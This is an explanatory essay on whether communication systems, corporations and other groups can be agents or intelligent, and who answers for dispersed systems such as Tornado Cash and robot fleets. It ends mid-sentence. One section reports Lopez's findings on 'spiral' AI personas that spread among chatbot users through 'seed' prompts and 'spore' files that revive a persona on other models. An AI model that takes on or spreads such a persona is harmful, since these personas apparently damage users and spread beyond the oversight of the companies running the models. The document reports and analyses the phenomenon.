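# Can a communication system be intelligent, and who answers for a system with no single location or author?

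## What is a communication system, and what is being asked about it?

A communication system is a set of messages that prompt further messages, together with the people, machines and media that carry them. A company's memos and meetings form one such system, and a market's offers and prices form another. These systems often produce results that no participant planned, and some of those results look like the work of something with a purpose. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether such a system could be an agent, whether it could be intelligent, and who should answer for what it does if it has no single location or author.

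People have long asked these questions about firms, churches and states. The questions have become more practical because some software now runs without an owner, and because language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more) now exchange messages with people and with one another.

### Four cases

A corporation pools money and labour, signs contracts in its own name and can outlast everyone who works for it. It has a registered office where courts can write to it, but its policies are harder to trace. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described how decisions in large public organisations pass through many people, how newcomers follow what they think is existing practice, and how people often leave before their own ideas have visibly failed. What the organisation does is then an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".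 Private firms can have the same problem. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy safety procedures throughout the ferry company, and sloppiness can become a company's policy without anyone choosing it.

An idea can pass between hosts, meaning any people, organisations or AI models that take up content and pass it on. Rumours and chain letters have always spread this way. A newer example is the persona, a recognisable character with its own style and stated interests that a user's prompts can lead a language model to take on. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described a family of personas, preoccupied with spirals and their own awakening, that multiplied among ChatGPT users from about April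 2025. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files that let a particular persona resume in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT and got the right sort of character about half the time. Such a persona exists in Reddit posts, saved files and chat histories at once, and it has at least four candidate authors: the user who posts, the model that composed most of the words, the company that trained the model, and the stranger who wrote the seed. The evidence is one person's reading of hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, which is decent evidence that the pattern exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

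Tornado Cash is ownerless software that runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of and add to only by rules they all apply. No copy is the master copy, so nobody can rewrite the record by taking over one machine. A blockchain can also hold programs, called smart contracts, that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. Tornado Cash consists of such programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and it runs wherever Ethereum's computers run. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* (2026) explains that it mixes many users' deposits together, which breaks the link between the address that paid in and the address that takes out. Its developers are known by name, but according to *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a note by the law firm BCLP, they irrevocably removed everyone's ability, including their own, to control the code that does the mixing.

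The last case is a population of AI agents that share messages. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out the steps of an assigned task on its own. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a similar imagined case, an earthquake relief mission of drones and ground robots from a range of countries. These machines are software agents in a general sense and need not run on language models. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a robot rescuing casualties, takes another route, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are much worse. It had not requested a new aerial map because a rule allowed that only if the existing map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. Every machine followed its rules. The fleet is scattered over the disaster zone, and its rules have several authors. The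 human supervisor set some of the rules, and others came with the machines, including a battery check that ignored the cold, probably because the drone came from a warm country.

### Agents, operators and responsibility

An agent is something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue those goals. List gives the example of a man who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Many animals and some robots are agents, since the definition doesn't require emotions, self-awareness or great skill. Whether a group of people can together be an agent depends on how they organise themselves.

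A host may or may not be an agent, and the word doesn't imply harm. Lopez uses a stronger term, calling a persona parasitic when the relationship damages the user, and she thinks this is true of most of the personas she found. A commenter on her post objected that the people who spread personas may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings in a precarious position. On that reading, they are misguided altruists and the analogy with parasites is wrong. They are hosts on either account, because they take up the content and pass it on.

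The operator of a system is whoever runs the machines or holds the permissions that the system depends on. The operators of the spiral personas are the AI companies and the sites that carry the posts. In the earthquake mission, the operator is mainly the supervisor, who can override the robots. Everyone who runs one of Ethereum's computers is an operator of Tornado Cash, and none of them can stop it by leaving. An operator need not have written anything in the system or even know that it exists.

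To be responsible for an outcome is to be a fit target of praise or blame for it. Causing the outcome is not enough, and neither is being an agent. A hurricane causes damage but is not an agent. A dog that bites is an agent, but on List's view non-human animals cannot bear responsibility, because they cannot judge whether their choices are right or wrong and respond to that judgement.

### What accountability requires

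Writers often use "accountability" to mean responsibility, among many other things. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and narrowed it to a relation that an observer can check for. In this relation, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

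The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a single journalist or a whole parliament, but it has to be a specific forum. Publishing information to the world at large is transparency, which helps a forum do its work but cannot replace one. For example, anyone can read Tornado Cash's code and follow its transactions on the blockchain, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to explain them.

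The clause about consequences is more contentious. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who disagree, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if none follows, separates being called to account from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because a forum may also approve and reward, and because "sanctions" would leave out ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at getting a wrong put right. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

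Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, and it is only one form of control. Orders, financial incentives and regulations all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain what they did. When Reddit moderators remove a persona's posts, which Lopez says happens quickly in communities meant for humans, they control its spread without requiring it to explain its conduct.

Responsibility and accountability can therefore exist without each other. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which two people meet on a bus because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them, and the two later marry. The third passenger is responsible for the marriage only in a causal sense, and nobody will call that passenger to account for it. Conversely, a minister may be accountable to parliament for an error by a clerk the minister has never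 met, even if the fault lies wholly with the clerk.

The earthquake story shows what account-giving can achieve when there is little basis for blame. The supervisor questions the supply robot, then the rescue robot, then the supply robot again, and finds the rule about old maps. The remedy is to cut the threshold from a day to an hour and send a large drone with the urgent supplies. The supervisor also orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing maintenance, and a few days later several drones stop working. A superior then calls the supervisor to account, so the supervisor, who was the forum in the first inquiry, becomes the actor in the second. The case is invented, and it is convenient because every robot in it can report accurately why it acted as it did.

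### Four questions that run together

People who argue about such cases tend to conflate four questions: whether the thing is one system, whether it is an agent, whether it is intelligent, and whether anyone can hold it to account. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

It can be hard to say what counts as one system, because that depends on where its boundaries are drawn. Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the language model as mostly the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology*, written in reply, treats the persona as only a symptom of a replicating pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. This matters for how one treats a friendly persona, because the persona could be sincere and benign while the underlying pattern spreads in a way that harms people. Two readers who disagree about whether "the system" has goals may mean different things by the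 term.

Drawing a communication system's boundary does not settle whether the system is an agent. The calls, replies and pickets of a strike form one system of messages, and the strikers may share an intention. List still attributes agency to the individual workers, who act together without forming an additional agent.

A market can solve a problem without having a goal. After a poor harvest, the price of grain rises. Bakers waste less, some buyers switch to potatoes, and farmers elsewhere plant more wheat the next season. Scarce grain goes to the people who will pay most for it, which solves a hard allocation problem but doesn't guarantee that the hungriest will eat. Although every buyer and seller has aims, the market itself has no target for how much bread the town should eat and takes no steps to reach one. If intelligence means solving problems well, a market has some claim to it, even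 though it fails the test for an agent.

Systems that represent, want and act without being intelligent are just as easy to find. Suppose a committee of three looks after a village hall. It records what it takes to be the state of the building in its minutes, wants to keep the hall open, and spends its budget accordingly. On any ordinary reading, the committee represents, wants and acts. But it isn't intelligent, because it repaints the same damp wall every spring without ever looking for the leak.

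Accountability depends on external arrangements, namely whether a forum exists and whether it has anything to take away. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept the liability of corporate bodies in civil, administrative and even criminal law. A court can therefore turn directly to the organisation without first working out which official did what, or deciding whether organisations have beliefs. Even a dormant company with one director can receive a summons. A spiral persona will discuss its own conduct for as long as someone keeps typing, and this is the part of account-giving that looks most intelligent, but it is under no obligation to do so and has no money, licence or post to lose.

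The questions are still linked. Anyone who wants to blame a system, and not just fine it, has to show that it meets a fairly demanding standard of agency. A forum that needs only explanations and compensation can often get both from the people who represent the system, without settling whether the system meets that standard.

### No single location and no single author

The lack of a single location and the lack of a single author create different problems. To enforce a rule, authorities need something within reach, such as premises, a bank account, a server or a person in custody, and a system with no single location may offer nothing whose seizure would make a difference. The lack of a single author can make it hard to blame anyone, because the outcome may not have been any one person's choice.

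No individual's fault seemed to match the size of the ferry disaster. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. Enforcement was not the obstacle, because the company had an address and a court could have fined it or restricted its permission to operate.

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office put the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the office had exceeded its statutory powers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that the service's unchangeable contracts are not the "property" that the statute covers, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. Prosecutors did find someone to hold responsible. They charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, and in August 2025 a jury convicted him of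 conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. According to CVJ.CH, the judge has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, and as of August 2026 she had not ruled on a motion to overturn the conviction.

Imprisoning Storm would not stop the program. Knowing that he helped write it gives us a place to start when assigning blame for what other people did with it, but does not settle who is to blame. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he knowingly helped criminals conceal over $1 billion. Much of the moral weight of that allegation rests on the word "knowingly".

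A dispersed service is easier for a court to deal with when somebody runs it, because the court can ask whether that person's conduct is tied to a particular place. Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, another cryptocurrency mixer, argued that his case did not belong in a Washington court. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 the appeals court there upheld his conviction and found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to the District.

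The spiral personas present both difficulties, with copies in many places and authorship divided among users, models and companies. The relief robots present mainly the second. They are scattered, but one supervisor can override them all, so an order to stop would work even when nobody can say whose fault the delay was. That supervisor is part of the scenario, but Cranefield and Oren are interested in open systems more generally, where the agents may answer to different organisations and pursue different goals, and there may be no supervisor whose orders reach every machine.

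## Can communication form a system apart from the people who communicate?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) thought it could. He held that a society consists of communications, and that its members, with their bodies and thoughts, belong to its surroundings. His theory gives a reason why the search for a system's author may fail. If each message responds to earlier messages, and nobody's thoughts enter the sequence, the outcome may be something nobody had in mind.

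Luhmann's idea of a system is narrower than the ordinary one because it leaves out the people, machines and media that carry the messages. He agreed that communication would stop without them, but he counted them as conditions for the system rather than parts of it.

### Information, utterance and understanding

Luhmann defined a communication as a combination of three selections, each a choice among alternatives. Tække (2025), in *Cognition as Communication*, illustrates them with an exam grade. The information is that the student got an A and not some other grade. The utterance is the way the examiner gives the grade, perhaps firmly or hesitantly. The understanding is what the student makes of it, which requires distinguishing the grade from how it was given. A student who only hears the examiner cough has perceived something, but no communication has taken place.

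Understanding in this sense doesn't have to be correct. Luhmann's *Social Systems* (1984), quoted in Maurer's *Communication and Language in Niklas Luhmann's Systems-Theory*, counts misunderstanding as a kind of understanding. The receiver therefore decides whether a communication has happened. Elena Esposito's *Artificial Communication?* (2017) gives the example of someone who waves away a fly while an onlooker takes the gesture for a goodbye. If the onlooker later gets in touch about it, a communication has occurred, although the first person meant nothing by the wave. But no communication occurs when a book goes unread.

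Luhmann rejected the idea that communication moves a thought from one head to another. An examiner may be bored or feel sorry for a student, but the student can respond only to the grade and the way the examiner gave it. Esposito, who works within Luhmann's theory, calls it a paradox that communication depends entirely on minds that pay attention, yet none of their thoughts is part of it. Someone who reads a geologist's article about layers of rock may draw a conclusion that the geologist never had in mind and perhaps doesn't know.

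If minds are closed to one another in this way, it is hard to see how communication ever starts. Sociologists since Talcott Parsons have called this difficulty double contingency. Two people could each act in various ways, each one's choice depends on what the other will do, and both know this. Suppose two strangers reach a narrow doorway together, each willing to go second if the other goes first. Both might wait, but any gesture by one gives the other something to respond to. When they meet at the same door the next morning, they already have an expectation about who goes first, though neither of them designed it. On Luhmann's account, social order grows out of such situations because earlier communications narrow what people expect from later ones.

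### How a court ruling stays law

Luhmann took the term autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They used it for living things such as cells, whose components form a network of processes that keeps producing those components. Luhmann thought communications also produce further communications. Unlike cell tissue, though, communications can't be stored up. Dirk Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, explains that they vanish almost as soon as they occur, so a social system ends unless further communications connect to them. Luhmann's *Theory of Society, Volume 1*, which first appeared in German in 1997, therefore treats society as the always uncertain answer to the question of what comes next in communication.

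Law shows how this might work. Suppose that a court orders a landlord who knew about a broken stair to compensate a visitor who fell on it. The information is that the landlord must pay, when the court could have dismissed the claim. The utterance is a reasoned judgment given in court. The same judge would make no law by saying the same words at dinner. The understanding comes from other people, some of them much later. A lawyer cites the ruling on behalf of a customer who slipped in a shop, and the shop's lawyer answers that it covers only landlords. The second court extends the ruling to shopkeepers, and a third declines to extend it to people who have friends over for supper. Together, these decisions form a rule about dangerous premises that no single judge wrote. Even a court that wants to overrule the first decision has to refer to it, and so adds another communication to the series.

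The first judge's private thoughts don't affect whether lawyers cite her judgment. She may have pitied the visitor or wanted to finish early. Even if she admits in a memoir that she got the case wrong, lawyers will go on citing the judgment. Luhmann calls this operational closure, meaning that only communications can add to a system of communications, and only legal communications can add to law.

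A closed system still depends causally on its surroundings, as Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) note in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*. But the surroundings alone don't determine its response, which also depends on how the system is already organised. For example, a bribe can change how a judge decides, but the judge can't give it as a ground for the decision. If the bribe is discovered, an appeal court will deal with it in legal terms, probably by setting the judgment aside.

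Some of these outside influences are permanent. Luhmann used the term structural coupling for a lasting dependence between two systems, in which each can disturb and limit the other without supplying any of its parts. Language couples minds with communication. Maurer reports Luhmann's example of reading, in which a reader has largely to set other thoughts aside to follow a text, and has to stop when tired. The text holds the reader's attention and the reader keeps the communication going, but the text and the reader's thoughts remain separate. The courts depend on their judges in the same way. If judges stopped reading the papers, there would soon be no new rulings for anyone to cite.

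### Can a machine take part?

Luhmann's definition leaves out the participants' thoughts, so it might allow a participant that has none. Esposito explored this possibility in 2017 and in a 2022 book. She argues that software became useful when its designers stopped trying to copy the mind, just as people first flew when they stopped building machines that flapped their wings. In her view, the programs reproduce the ability to communicate, so she prefers the term "artificial communication" to "artificial intelligence".

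Her main example is PageRank, the method Google used from 1998 to rank web pages. It ranked a page by the links pointing to it rather than by its content, and gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. Each link recorded somebody's judgement that a page was worth a visit. People then used the rankings to decide what to read and link to, which changed the rankings. Search results therefore drew on many people's choices, although none of those people had been asked the searcher's question or knew how Google would use their links.

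Not every responsive device does this. People learn the time from a clock without supposing that the clock meant to tell them. Robotic toys react to a child's behaviour, and the child reads intentions into the reaction. Esposito compares such a toy to a mirror, because the child sees only its own perspective from a new angle. A search engine is like a mirror in which the user sees everybody else. She calls this "virtual double contingency", since the response is unpredictable and answers the user's own question, even though the program has no perspective of its own.

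In a 1981 article, Luhmann described his own box of index cards as a partner in communication. He had built it up over several decades, cross-referencing the cards so elaborately that a query could bring up combinations he had never stored. Esposito accepts that communication took place, though nobody would call the box a person. She is more cautious about algorithms in general, and leaves open whether we should count our dealings with them as communication or find another word.

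Some of what Esposito wrote about algorithms is dated. She says that translation programs work without any understanding, and that no algorithm can generate possibilities that the data don't already imply. But Zönnchen and colleagues cite evidence that a language model given only the moves of a board game formed an internal representation of the state of the board, which looks like at least a modest kind of understanding. Esposito also discusses AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that experts thought no human would have played. AlphaGo had refined its play over millions of games against itself. Its data implied the move only if "implied" covers almost anything that the rules of Go allow. These doubts don't undermine her account of communication, which depends on where the program's material comes from and what the user does with the answer.

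Baecker sets stricter conditions for a participant. He points out that earlier societies also counted gods, devils, animals and plants as partners in communication, so the idea that only humans communicate is fairly recent. His own conditions are independence, meaning that a participant is free to turn away and leave; self-reference, meaning that it can tell itself apart from the communication it is taking part in; and enough complexity that the others can't see through it, so that each can control only its own side of the exchange. He also suggests that a practical sign of communication is participants correcting an error because somebody has pointed it out.

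When Baecker wrote, he thought computers were probably not yet participants in communication. Language models now easily pass some of his tests. They revise an answer when a user objects, and they are opaque even to their developers. Independence is a harder test, because a chatbot that has to answer every prompt is not free to leave, and it is unclear whether a refusal its developer trained into it counts as turning away.

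Zönnchen and colleagues place language models between tools and participants. A conventional program does exactly what its code specifies, and when it surprises its users, they assume it is broken. Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour in this way. The model takes its patterns from a huge record of past communication, and a prompt influences the reply without determining it. Zönnchen and colleagues call the model a hybrid system that computes while people and societies supply the meaning. They think it lacks "re-entry", the ability to apply the distinction between itself and its surroundings to its own operations. An immune system tells the body's cells from invaders but can't examine how it does so, whereas scientists can ask whether their own methods for establishing what is true are reliable.

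The argument for denying re-entry to language models is weaker than the description of the hybrid. It is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and the authors say only that they are highly sceptical. They admit that a model reasoning step by step produces questions, such as whether the last step was correct, and that the answers affect what it writes next. They treat this as plausible text and not as reflection, which may be right, but they offer no test that would distinguish the two.

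### Do messages do anything?

Critics of Luhmann say that only people act, since a judgment in a filing cabinet has no effect until somebody takes it out. To them, "communication produces communication" just means that people reply to one another. Tække, who is sympathetic to the theory, admits that minds seem inescapable, because somebody has to do the understanding. He replies that much of how an act is understood depends on the social setting. Walking into a colleague's room without knocking is normal in one organisation and rude in another. What the act means depends on norms that grew out of earlier communication, and not just on how the colleague takes it.

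This is true, but it proves less than Luhmann claimed. The norm about knocking exists because many people have learned it and expect one another to follow it. The example shows that no single mind fixes the meaning of the act, but not that minds can be left out. Tække also reports Luhmann's comparison between explaining society through individuals and explaining a house by its bricks alone. A pile of bricks is not a house, but a house does consist of bricks, whereas Luhmann denied that society consists of people at all.

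Systems theorists have other reasons for starting from communication. Stichweh (2000), in *Systems theory as an alternative to action theory*, traces Luhmann's choice partly to the need to keep minds and social systems distinct, and partly to changes in the world such as the rise of an information society. He also mentions the difference between action and experience. A theory of action concentrates on whoever speaks, whereas a communication in Luhmann's sense is incomplete until somebody takes it in. Leydesdorff (2009), in *‘Interaction’ versus ‘action’ in Luhmann’s sociology of communication*, includes both actions and interactions. Actions happen at a particular time, and interactions give them their meaning afterwards. On that view, the judge in the staircase case acted when she gave judgment, and later lawyers and judges made her judgment a precedent.

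A more modest version of the theory can accept that only people, and perhaps machines, act. On this version, we can often predict the next message better from the earlier messages than from the people present. If every judge were replaced with another trained judge, the rule about dangerous premises would probably survive with small changes, whereas the same judges would decide the next case differently if they had different precedents. How far this holds is an empirical question, and it will hold less well for a family argument than for contract law. Even this modest version can explain how an organisation keeps a policy that nobody in it would defend.

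### Who draws the boundary?

The next objection is that a sociologist can draw a line around any set of messages and call it a system. Luhmann (2006), in *System as Difference*, published in English after his death, divides the history of the field into theories of closed systems, of open systems that deal with an environment, and of observing or self-referential systems, and he derives his own approach mainly from the last. By "observing" he meant drawing a distinction and marking one side of it, which need not involve a mind. On this view, an observing system draws the line between itself and its environment as it operates, so the sociologist should adopt that line and not invent another. Tække's example is an organisation, which reproduces itself through decisions that refer to earlier decisions, so outsiders can identify it by following those decisions.

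The answer works well where participants have procedures for deciding what belongs. Courts rule on whether a matter is within their jurisdiction. A corporation's minutes record which decisions are the company's and which are only staff opinions. Tornado Cash has an unusually sharp boundary because Ethereum's shared rules determine which transactions count, although it is doubtful whether the network's computers understand anything in Luhmann's sense. The spiral personas are a much harder case because, although their users have words for seeds and spores, nobody has the job of deciding whether a post belongs to the family or merely resembles posts that do. The observer has to draw much of that boundary, and two careful observers could disagree without either having made a mistake.

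Baecker concedes more generally that nobody can see or prove closure, or even a system. Both are assumptions that may or may not help a researcher look for evidence. Admitting this is more honest, and it also makes the theory harder to refute. We can ask whether it is useful to treat the law as a closed system of communications, but the usefulness of doing so wouldn't prove that the law exists as a separate thing in the way that a cell does.

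### Does the theory hide power?

If communications produce communications, nobody seems to be giving orders or profiting from them. Luhmann's theory can be suspected of ignoring power in this way because he set out to describe society, not to judge it. Jürgen Habermas, who argued with him for about thirty years, developed a theory of what a good society would be. Tække sees an implicit anti-totalitarianism in Luhmann's theory, since politics, science and the economy each work in their own terms and none can take over the rest. For example, a government can't make a false result true by decree, even if it can cut the laboratory's funding.

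Systems theorists can also reply that their theory has a place for power. Baecker lists power with money, truth and love among the media that help a communication succeed, which means getting others to accept what they might have refused. He adds that people give up some independence when they take part in communication, on terms that vary widely and need not be balanced or voluntary. Pure violence ends communication because it leaves the other person no choice.

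These replies deal with power that people exercise by communicating, as when a manager gives an instruction or a minister makes a threat. They are less convincing about people who control the conditions under which others communicate. Even if no one system dominates the others, one company may own the machines that most people use. In her search engine example, Esposito describes users as organising the web through their links and clicks, but Google chose which of their actions to count, and by her account it was using more than 200 signals. She notes that people who rely on the programs that select information normally have no access to them. Someone who analysed only the messages could easily overlook the operator's choices because the users' choices appear throughout.

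### Self-production and goals

There is good reason, then, to treat the communications in a body of law or a large company as one system with some independence from the individuals involved. Luhmann's theory does not support the further claim that the system is trying to keep itself going. Baecker places purpose, intention and action in the system's surroundings, together with consciousness. Communications constantly refer to purposes, and he thinks a system could not steer itself without purposes to refer to. But a court that discusses what a legislature intended does not give the law an intention of its own.

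Continuing is also different from aiming to continue. If lawyers stop citing the staircase ruling, it will drop out of use, and nothing in the body of law will try to revive it. Something with a goal tends to try other means when the usual ones fail. When a company loses its largest customer, for example, its staff may compare sales with a target, report the shortfall and look for new buyers. They can do this because the company has procedures for assessing its situation and acting on it. A system of communications can reproduce itself for centuries without such procedures.

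## When does a group count as an agent?

We can judge whether a group is an agent by the same definition that List uses for a man who goes to get some tea. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit say an agent must have representational states, motivational states and the capacity to act on them.

A "state" here is anything that functions as a belief or a desire. In a company, a sales forecast that the board has adopted might be one if managers plan around it, whether or not they privately believe it. A sales target is a motivational state if people change what they do when results fall short, but not if the company only displays it.

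List allows for deep conflicts among members over a group's direction, so long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent, as the example of the strikers showed.

A group's beliefs are harder to identify when its members disagree. Attributing the majority's beliefs to the group can fail with as few as three people.

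### The discursive dilemma

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three judges who hear a claim for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The judges' opinions are as follows:

| | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
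|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly. If they vote only on the outcome, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each premise separately and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses, because a majority accepts each premise. The results differ because A and C accept one premise, B and C accept the other, and only C accepts both.

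Legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma, since any group that gives reasons for its decisions can face it. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) explains that the new name also shifted attention from the conflict between two voting methods to a contradiction in what the group accepts. The court accepts by majority that negligence caused the harm, that there was a duty of care, that these two facts together make the defendant liable, and that the defendant is not liable. These four claims are inconsistent, and no judge accepts them all.

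A group that wants consistent views must therefore overrule its majority somewhere. The court could find the defendant liable, although A and B disagree. It could instead keep the majority's verdict and give up a premise, for instance by holding that there was no duty of care, although B and C think there was. Pettit considers two ways to avoid the choice. The group could insist on unanimity, but then it would have no view on many pressing questions. Or it could decline to work out the implications of its views, which would make it hard for anyone to rely on them.

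A group that votes on the premises can overrule all of its members, not just a majority. In another of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection works and everyone can bear the loss of pay. One employee doubts that the protection works, another doubts that the danger is serious, and a third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two out of three accept each premise, so a chair who took a vote on each premise and drew the conclusion that followed would commit the company to the sacrifice.

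The dilemma can also develop over time, through separate votes. Suppose that a tennis club's members vote in January not to raise fees and in March to hire a coach. By June, the club can keep to both decisions only by cutting something else, but a majority may vote against any cuts. This can happen even if each member votes consistently. One might want low fees, a coach and cuts; another might want low fees, no coach and no cuts; and a third might want higher fees to pay for the coach.

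List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no way of counting votes can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, counts every member equally, and settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition, using the same rule for all of them. Voting on the premises avoids this result only because it treats premises differently from conclusions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) compares their theorem with Arrow's theorem, a result in economics about groups ranking three or more alternatives.

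Pettit concludes that groups which impose consistency in this way have minds of their own. The dilemma shows that we can't always find out what a group thinks by polling its members on the same question. But the group's view may still come entirely from the members and their rules, since anyone who knew all the judges' votes and the court's procedure could work out the verdict.

### Decision structures and the intentional stance

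A company has far more elaborate rules than a court for turning individual opinions into decisions, and the American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that these rules make it an agent. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, what French called a corporation's internal decision structure consists of an organisational chart, which sets out levels of authority, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. Together they combine what many people intend and do into one corporate decision.

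Suppose the directors of a bakery all privately think it should close one of its shops. The bakery hasn't decided anything until they vote at a proper meeting. One director may vote for the closure to save the rent, and another to avoid the drive. The minutes record the shop's losses as the reason, and the manager who closes the shop acts on that reason, whatever she thinks of it.

French contrasted such organisations with aggregates, such as crowds, which are no more than the people in them. He applied the distinction to the US Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United v. FEC (2010), which some people thought his work had encouraged. Justice Antonin Scalia had written that corporate speech is the speech of many individuals who have associated in a common cause. French disagreed, because what a corporation says need not match what its employees or shareholders believe.

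However, organisational charts often give a poor picture of how companies decide. Two executives may settle a plan over lunch and have the board approve it a week later. If people then act on the board's approval, the formal structure still has some effect, but an outsider who studied only the chart would miss much of what happened.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on behaviour. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and to predict that it will do what makes sense given them. List reports that Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an agent. A volcano fails the test because physics explains it better. An airline probably passes, because we can predict that it will respond if a competitor cuts fares on one of the airline's most profitable routes, even if we know nothing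 about the people who set its prices.

List draws on similar successes to argue that group agents are real. Economists explain firms as maximising profit, and List suggests that such a firm may fit the model of a self-interested agent better than any human does. Political scientists often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as players in a strategic game. If we can't make sense of such bodies without treating them as agents, we have the same kind of reason to believe that they are agents as physicists have to believe in gravity. The reason is provisional because a better theory may not need group agents.

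### Is talk of group agents only shorthand?

Many philosophers accept that talk of group agency is useful but deny that it describes anything beyond the members. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals act and answer for what they do, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Fourie considers Manuel Velasquez's version of the objection the strongest. Velasquez held that corporate actions always originate in members, even though the corporation shapes their intentions. He later added that only individuals literally have beliefs and purposes, because only they have conscious minds. In his view, we ascribe beliefs to a group by analogy, or because someone, often the legal system, has declared that we should treat it as if it had them.

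Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". List's conditions don't mention consciousness, so a company could satisfy them without being conscious. Someone who thinks that beliefs require a conscious mind will deny that companies have beliefs, however well we can predict what they do.

Kirk Ludwig's objection does not depend on consciousness. According to *The Architecture of Collective Action* (2020), a review of one of his books, he explains what pluralities of people do in terms of individual agency, and then explains institutions in terms of pluralities. When two neighbours carry a table, there is one event with two agents, and no third agent called "the neighbours". Institutions add roles and rules, which Ludwig thinks work like the rules of chess, in that people play by intentionally following them. A company's sale of a factory would then be something people do together by following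 rules they accept, including one that lets a particular person sign.

In the discursive dilemma, a court can reach a finding that most of its judges reject. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, argues that this apparent counterexample succeeds only against a simplified version of his individualist analysis. An individualist can say that the judges jointly follow a rule under which their votes on the premises settle the verdict. They produce the finding together, just as two people can produce a compromise that neither wanted.

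Michael Bratman explains institutional agency in terms of individuals whose plans fit together in the right way. *Bratman on institutional agency* objects that this doesn't explain the reasons for which institutions believe and act, although we rely on those reasons when we evaluate institutions. For example, we might criticise a hospital for ignoring its infection records even if no single employee had seen enough of them to notice a pattern.

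*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* treats part of the dispute as an empirical question about the US Supreme Court. Sometimes a majority of the justices supports one rationale while only a minority supports the Court's stated premise. If later courts gave both equal weight as precedent, that would suggest the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave more weight to the rationale with majority support, the Court's view would seem to reduce to the views of its members. Either result would concern how lawyers read one unusual institution, so it would be weak evidence about companies.

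Ludwig is probably right that nothing happens in a group unless individuals do something, but the group-level description is still useful. If the airline replaced everyone in its pricing department, we would still expect it to respond to the competitor's lower fares, and we couldn't predict this from a description of particular employees. "The average family has 1.7 children" is also shorthand, but nobody can use it to predict what the average family would do if its rent went up. Treating a firm as an agent often lets us make such predictions, which gives us a way to test whether the treatment is justified.

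### A test based on interventions

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) develop a test for whether a group counts as an agent. They ask whether a simple model that treats the group as one agent with one goal correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the group or its circumstances. Unlike many philosophical accounts, the test doesn't require the members to share intentions or think about one another.

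Past behaviour alone can't show whether a group is an agent. A company that has raised its prices every spring might be pursuing profit or following a habit. If demand collapses one winter, a company pursuing profit would probably not raise its prices the following spring, but one following a habit would.

The test compares a detailed causal model, which includes every member, with the simple one. Each member has a policy, meaning a rule for what to do given what it observes. A mapping τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple model, and a mapping ω does the same for interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the following holds for every intervention y that ω covers:

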